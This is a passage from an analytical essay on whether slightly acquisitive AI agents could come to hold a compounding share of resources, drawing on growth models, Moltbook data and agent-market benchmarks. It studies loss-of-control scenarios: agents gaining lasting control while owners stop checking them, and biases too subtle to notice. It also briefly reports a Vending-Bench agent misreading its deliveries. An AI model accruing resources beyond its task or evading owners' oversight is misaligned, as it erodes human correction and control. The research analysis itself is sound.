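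In their model, a single agent ends up with everything even with no tax and fair odds, because the rich stake a smaller part of their wealth in each encounter. So if one AI agent came to hold most of some resource, that alone would be poor evidence that it had an acquisitive bias.

Taxes that rise with wealth are more effective against a patient agent. Sarte (1997), in *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium*, shows that under a progressive tax, households with different degrees of patience can all keep an income in the long run. Suppose capital returns 6% before tax, and a more patient household requires 4% after tax while a less patient one requires 5%. The more patient household accumulates until it pays a third of its return in tax, and the other stops when it pays a sixth, so the more patient household ends up richer but does not own everything.

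Shutdown does not require such fine tuning. If each agent has a 5% chance of being switched off during each doubling, only about 36% survive 20 doublings.

Researchers disagree about whether people would use these tools. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken resistance, because companies that keep close human oversight will lose ground to those that don't, and the winners will use their economic power to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised opposition, even though the spread of earlier technologies involved a good deal of conflict. He adds that people act on their expectations, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail, so a backlash could begin long before AI systems hold many resources.

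Jedlička has found a real gap, but he describes his historical analogies as mainly heuristic, and they cannot show that opposition would be strong enough. A slight bias takes effect slowly, which gives people plenty of time to correct it but also makes it hard to see. An agent with a 5% edge looks much like a lucky one until it has very large holdings, so nobody would organise against it before then.

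### Who holds the gain?

The money in an AI agent's account normally belongs by law to a person or a company, so the owner, rather than the agent, is the node, and the agent's bias is part of the owner's fitness. If the owner leaves the profits invested, the owner grows faster than competitors, and the result is ordinary concentration of wealth among humans, achieved using AI. Spending the profits cancels the effect of the bias.

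The developer can gain without holding any resources at the start. If its agents manage 30% of all resources and it charges a tenth of what they gain, it receives about 3% of all contested resources. Its clients may be worse off than they think. If an agent gains 5% more than an ordinary one, the fee leaves its owner with 94.5% of what an ordinary agent with no fee would have earned.

An agent holds resources itself only if it has lasting control over them and nobody else can reclaim them. Kulveit and colleagues consider it possible that some AI systems will "effectively own themselves". An agent can also gain control without owning anything, if its owner stops checking how it allocates money and would not know how to take over. The premise that owners take back an agent's gains then holds legally but not in practice.

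### What if many copies share one bias?

Developers usually run many copies of a single model as agents, so if one copy has a slight bias, the others probably do too. The effects of luck largely cancel out over thousands of copies.

Suppose copies of one model hold 30% of all resources, make up 30% of newcomers, and have a 5% edge. At r = 1, their joint share settles at about 31%. At r = 0.02, it reaches about 37% after total resources have doubled ten times, and would eventually reach about 75%. The joint share starts much higher than any single agent's could, so even a modest rise involves a lot of resources. Each copy still holds only a small part of the joint share, and the split among copies is random.

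How much this matters depends on the risk in question. If the concern is that a single agent will gain a commanding position, copies that compete with each other are no more dangerous than any other rivals, and their combined share matters only if they cooperate. Cooperation between copies makes little difference to the risk that humans lose influence, which Kulveit and colleagues argue for, because resources that any copy controls are no longer under human direction.

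A shared bias is also easier to remove than one that arose separately in thousands of unrelated agents. A developer who discovers a shared bias can retrain the model and update every copy at once, rather than having to find and correct the bias in each agent.

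## What does the evidence on AI agents show?

Researchers have put AI agents into networks, online forums and simulated markets and recorded who gained links, attention or money. Some of the results are relevant to the five premises, although the researchers were not testing them. The best evidence concerns the premise that gains grow in proportion to holdings, because several studies have looked at whether AI agents prefer partners that already have many links.

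### Do language models link to the best connected?

In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models*, De Marzo, Pietronero and Garcia (2023) grew networks by letting GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old, choose the links. Each new agent saw a randomly ordered list of all existing agents, with each one's three-character name and current degree, and picked a fixed number of them to link to. The prompt gave no rule for choosing.

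In further runs they hid the degrees, reshuffled the names before every choice, or did both.

| | Newcomers see degrees | Newcomers do not see degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Names stay fixed | A few agents get nearly all the links | Very unequal degrees, unrelated to age |
| Names reshuffled each time | A power law, with older agents ahead | Close to a random network |

GPT-3.5 favoured certain letter sequences, so a fixed name worked much like a fixed fitness. This made it possible to turn fitness and feedback on and off separately, which nobody can do with a real network. When newcomers saw only names, degrees became unequal, but an agent's existing links did not help it gain more. When newcomers could also see degrees, a few agents received nearly all the links. The same model produced no such extreme hubs when the names were reshuffled, so feedback alone cannot explain them.

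This is the closest match to the fitness rule in any experiment on AI agents, but it provides little evidence about slight advantages. De Marzo and colleagues did not measure how strongly GPT-3.5 favoured the popular names. In the original model, a single node must be more than twice as fit as its rivals to keep a finite share, so the preference may well have been large.

The result for reshuffled names also differs from what the simplest model predicts. Degrees followed a power law with an exponent of 1.93 ± 0.12, while strictly proportional feedback among equally fit nodes gives 3 when r = 1. De Marzo and colleagues judged from successive snapshots of the network that feedback was proportional to degree, but they relied on the shape of a curve and gave no estimate of γ. A γ slightly above 1 might explain the heavier tail. An early leader could then also win permanently despite being less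 fit, so a small fitness advantage would not guarantee success.

Newer models seem to favour hubs more strongly. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) grew networks of 200 nodes with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showing each newcomer the existing links. All four models chose high-degree nodes more often than chance would predict, and GPT-3.5 had the weakest preference. GPT-3.5 picked hubs more often at a lower temperature, which makes a model's answers less random. If a model always picked the node with the most links, that node would get every new link regardless of fitness.

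The power-law exponents in this study are harder to use. Papachristou and Yuan treat a larger exponent as a sign of bigger hubs when they compare models, but as a sign of more evenly spread links when they compare prompts. Only the second interpretation is right, and a network of 200 nodes is too small to estimate an exponent reliably.

The preference for hubs also depends on the setting. When Papachristou and Yuan asked the models to choose new links for people in real networks, the models relied mostly on shared friends and similarity in a Facebook network, but often chose managers in a company network. A preference for shared friends can still favour hubs indirectly, as Vazquez's local rule does.

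In both studies, links require no resources and bring none, so the studies show whom a model picks from a list but not whether anything useful accumulates.

### Do some agents have a lasting advantage?

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) compared two types of agent at a time as they answered questions together or debated. Each network began with two agents of each type and grew for 100 steps. At every step, a program paired some agents, and one agent in each pair sent the other a message. The recipient then decided how many tokens (units of text), how many further rounds of communication and how much reasoning effort to allot to the connection.

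Part of the feedback was built into the program. The more communication a type had accumulated, the more likely the program was to pick that type, and it then picked one of the type's agents at random. An agent's connections therefore raised the chance of being picked equally for every agent of its type, including itself. This resembles an urn with two colours more than a network with individual hubs. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that, under certain assumptions, each type's share settles at a single value whatever happens early on, much as a fitness class's share does in the original model.

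Stronger models usually ended up with more influence, which Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured as outgoing communication divided by incoming communication. This held for GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B against Llama 3.1 8B, though the size of the gap varied with the task.

Changing an agent's instructions could affect its influence more than giving it a better model. When all agents ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, those told to act as Explainers became more influential than those told to act as Verifiers, and Proponents did better than Opponents in debates. These gaps remained when the less influential role had the stronger model. So an agent can gain an advantage from how it behaves rather than how skilled it is, and the argument about acquisitive bias depends on this. But this advantage came from a prompt, so anyone who rewrites the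 prompt can remove it. Part of the Explainers' lead may also come from how influence was measured, since their job is to send information.

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) studies lasting traits more directly by running the same agents through several simulated worlds. It finds that pairs of agents who form a sustained relationship in one world tend to form it again in others, and attributes this to stable features that make them likely to choose each other.

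Such reruns are valuable because luck differs from world to world while the agents stay the same. However, the recurring pattern here is mostly compatibility between particular agents, whereas fitness makes a node attractive to everyone. Pairs re-formed more often than chance would predict, even after allowing for how many partners each agent had, so general popularity alone does not explain the result.

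### What happened on Moltbook?

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social platform similar to Reddit where AI agents write posts, comment and vote. It provides the largest record of AI agents competing for attention over a long period. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) tracks the platform until early October and reports about 185,000 active agents, 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments.

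Attention was very unequal from the start. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found that the top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes in the first twelve days. Other measures give much lower figures. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 30 days, reports that the top 1% of agents had 29% of all engagement but only 10–12% of the links.

Agents that joined early also received far more upvotes. Price and colleagues divided agents into quarters by the date of their first post. The first quarter averaged 1,692 upvotes per agent and the last quarter 1.9, with medians of 21 and 1. The researchers call this consistent with preferential attachment but warn that early agents had more time to collect upvotes and may have differed in other ways.

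The warning is justified because early arrivals lead by a wide margin even when nobody prefers popular nodes. The table compares the observed ratios with those the growth formulas predict for equally fit nodes.

| | First quarter's median gain, relative to the last quarter's | First quarter's mean gain, relative to the last quarter's |
|---|---|---|
| Each new link goes to a random existing node | 16 times | 17 times |
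| Preferential attachment, r = 1 | 26 times | 42 times |
| Upvotes on Moltbook | 21 times | 884 times |

The observed medians fall between the two rules' predictions and don't show which rule fits better. The means are far higher than either rule predicts, but a few accounts cause much of that gap. One post had 886,840 upvotes, which is 59 times the number of accounts that posted or commented in the data. Price and colleagues could not see who had voted, so such totals may reflect automated voting more than the quality of a post.

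#### The leaders kept changing

A better test is whether the same agents keep gaining the most links. On a large platform, neither fitness nor degree changes much overnight, so under the fitness rule the agents that gain most today should also gain most tomorrow.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) drew a network of comments and replies for each day and ranked agents by PageRank, a score that is higher for agents who receive attention from other high-scoring agents. They found, by contrast, that the top agents' combined share dropped sharply after the first few days and that the most influential agents varied from day to day. Their method may exaggerate the turnover a little, because it separates the leaders from the rest at the largest gap between neighbouring scores, and a small change can move that gap.

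Inequality itself was more stable. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, measured it by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every agent has the same number of links and approaches 1 when one agent has them all. The coefficient stayed above 0.59 in each of eight weeks. The leaders could still change during that time, because the coefficient does not depend on which agents have the most links.

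Lu and colleagues attribute the inequality to the platform's design rather than to the agents. In their supporting experiments with 22 language models, the network structure was the same whichever model they used. But they had decided who would talk to whom, placing agents in pairs, in groups or around a central agent, so the structure could hardly have varied. The experiments therefore cannot show whether some agents would become hubs if agents could choose whom to talk to.

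Fading attention probably explains much of the turnover. De Marzo and colleagues found that the percentage growth in a post's comments falls with age roughly as 1/t^1.23. With an exponent above 1, this growth adds up to a finite total, so a post eventually stops gaining comments, as a paper does in the citation model. An agent then has to attract attention again with each new post. Of the growth rules considered earlier, attractiveness that fades seems the best match for posts, though *Emergence of Fragility*, another study of the platform, leaves the process behind its network to future work. (*Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026) does find hubs.)

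#### Entry, copying and human owners

By October, only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day, while the platform still received tens of thousands of comments. Having few newcomers normally protects existing leaders, but it protects them less here because agents were also publishing about 10,000 new posts a day, which compete for comments too.

A small advantage has also had little time to build up on Moltbook. Growth from a thousand comments to nearly 20 million is about 14 doublings. If the original fitness model applied exactly, an agent with a 5% edge throughout that growth would have only about 28% more comments than an ordinary agent of the same age.

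Li and colleagues' results give some support to the premise that rivals do not copy an advantage. They checked whether an agent's later posts became more like its own most popular posts, or more like others' posts that it had commented on, and found no sign of either. The test covered the content of posts, not how agents acquire resources. An agent's owner can still copy a successful rival by rewriting the agent's instructions.

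The data often don't show whether an advantage belongs to an agent or to its human owner. De Marzo and colleagues cite a security firm's investigation, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the platform's 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Lu and colleagues flagged 66% of agents as possible puppets because they showed at least one of four signs, such as duplicated content or synchronised posting. A popular agent may therefore owe its success to a determined owner.

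### How do AI agents choose sellers?

Markets involve resources more directly than votes do. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses such as restaurants and building contractors. The agents search for each other, exchange messages, make proposals and pay.

All the language models tested were severely biased towards the first proposal they received. Responding quickly gave a seller an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

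This resembles choice by rank, with speed in place of fitness. A proposal is first whether it arrives a moment or a minute before the others, so a tiny difference in speed can decide nearly every sale. The advantage disappears once a rival becomes slightly faster.

The large advantage in this experiment does not compound, because the market lacks the other half of the growth rule. In Freeman and Jordan's model, a node with more links is also more likely to be among the candidates. A seller in this market can search, send messages and proposals, collect messages and handle payments, but it cannot spend its earnings on reaching more customers. The platform also had no reviews or ratings, which might have helped past sales lead to new ones, though these were possible later additions.

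The evidence also concerns speed, which depends more on how an agent is engineered than on how much it wants business. Still, an agent eager for business might answer sooner and approach more customers, so a bias toward acquiring more could give it an advantage in a market where speed matters. Bansal and colleagues did not set out to test this.

### Is it skill or acquisitiveness?

To test the whole argument, researchers would have to measure how much an agent acquires beyond what its task requires, check whether this tendency persists across prompts and model versions, and see whether it raises long-run growth. Simulated businesses seem well suited to this because they record an agent's money over months of simulated time.

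The early results were mostly about competence. *Vending-Bench* (2025) put agents in charge of a single vending machine. In the shortest run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about 18 simulated days, the agent treated orders as delivered before they had arrived and failed to stock the machine. It tried to contact a support team that did not exist and decided to close the business. When charges continued, it complained by email about unauthorised fees. This kind of failure comes from losing track of the facts, regardless of how much the agent is trying to gain.

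Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year and adds hostile suppliers, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026). *AutoVend* (2026) describes an Arena version in which several agents compete, each with one machine. This fixed group of competitors is closer to a closed population than to a market that newcomers keep entering.

These benchmarks mainly measure how much money an agent accumulates, and making money is the agent's task. No amount is more than the task requires, so a high score could come from either an acquisitive agent or one that follows its instructions well.

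Each agent has only one machine, which also limits compounding. Once the machine is well stocked, extra money adds little to sales because space is limited. A better manager therefore earns a higher steady income rather than growing faster. In a fitness model, that advantage is closer to a fixed bonus than to a multiplier.

Even if agents could expand freely, their final balances would not separate skill from acquisitiveness. Suppose three agents run growing businesses:

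| Agent | Return on holdings per month | Part of the return reinvested | Growth per month | Relative fitness g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | 50% | 5% | 1 |
| More skilled | 10.5% | 50% | 5.25% | 1.05 |
| More acquisitive | 10% | 52.5% | 5.25% | 1.05 |

The skilled agent and the acquisitive one end up with the same holdings. An evaluator can tell them apart only by recording what each agent earned and what it chose to keep.

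A cleaner test would give agents a task with a known need, such as ten hours of computing time, and let them take more without penalty. If an agent took twelve hours under many different wordings of the task, and its successor did too, that would be evidence of a stable tendency. The evaluator would then need to let agents invest the surplus to see whether it compounds. Stated preferences, such as the aversion to coercive power reported in *Utility Engineering*, are weaker evidence than how much an agent takes and keeps.

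### Has anyone estimated an AI agent's fitness?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of f or g for an AI agent. Zhang and Krishnamurthy came closest when they fitted a model to agents' decisions and estimated how much communication each type allots, on average, to agents of its own type and of the other. Dividing one type's average by the other's would give something like a relative fitness per meeting. The researchers instead used the averages to predict how the balance between the types would change, with normalised errors of about 10% for the GPT pair and 13% for the Gemini pair. Their estimates are for types of agent in one kind of task, not for individual agents, and the prompt told each new agent to persuade others to connect with it.

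The joint method of Pham and colleagues would in principle work on Moltbook because its comments are dated, but most agents leave too little data. Price and colleagues found that 46% of accounts in the first twelve days posted or commented only once, and that the median account was active for less than three minutes. The agent with the widest audience received comments from 423 others. If we count each commenter as one link, chance would shift even that agent's growth over the next doubling by about as much as a 5% fitness advantage would.

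Researchers can avoid this problem in simulated worlds by restarting the same agents many times and averaging the results. For an agent that starts with 10 links and doubles them, averaging about 170 runs would reduce the typical effect of chance to half the effect of a 5% advantage.
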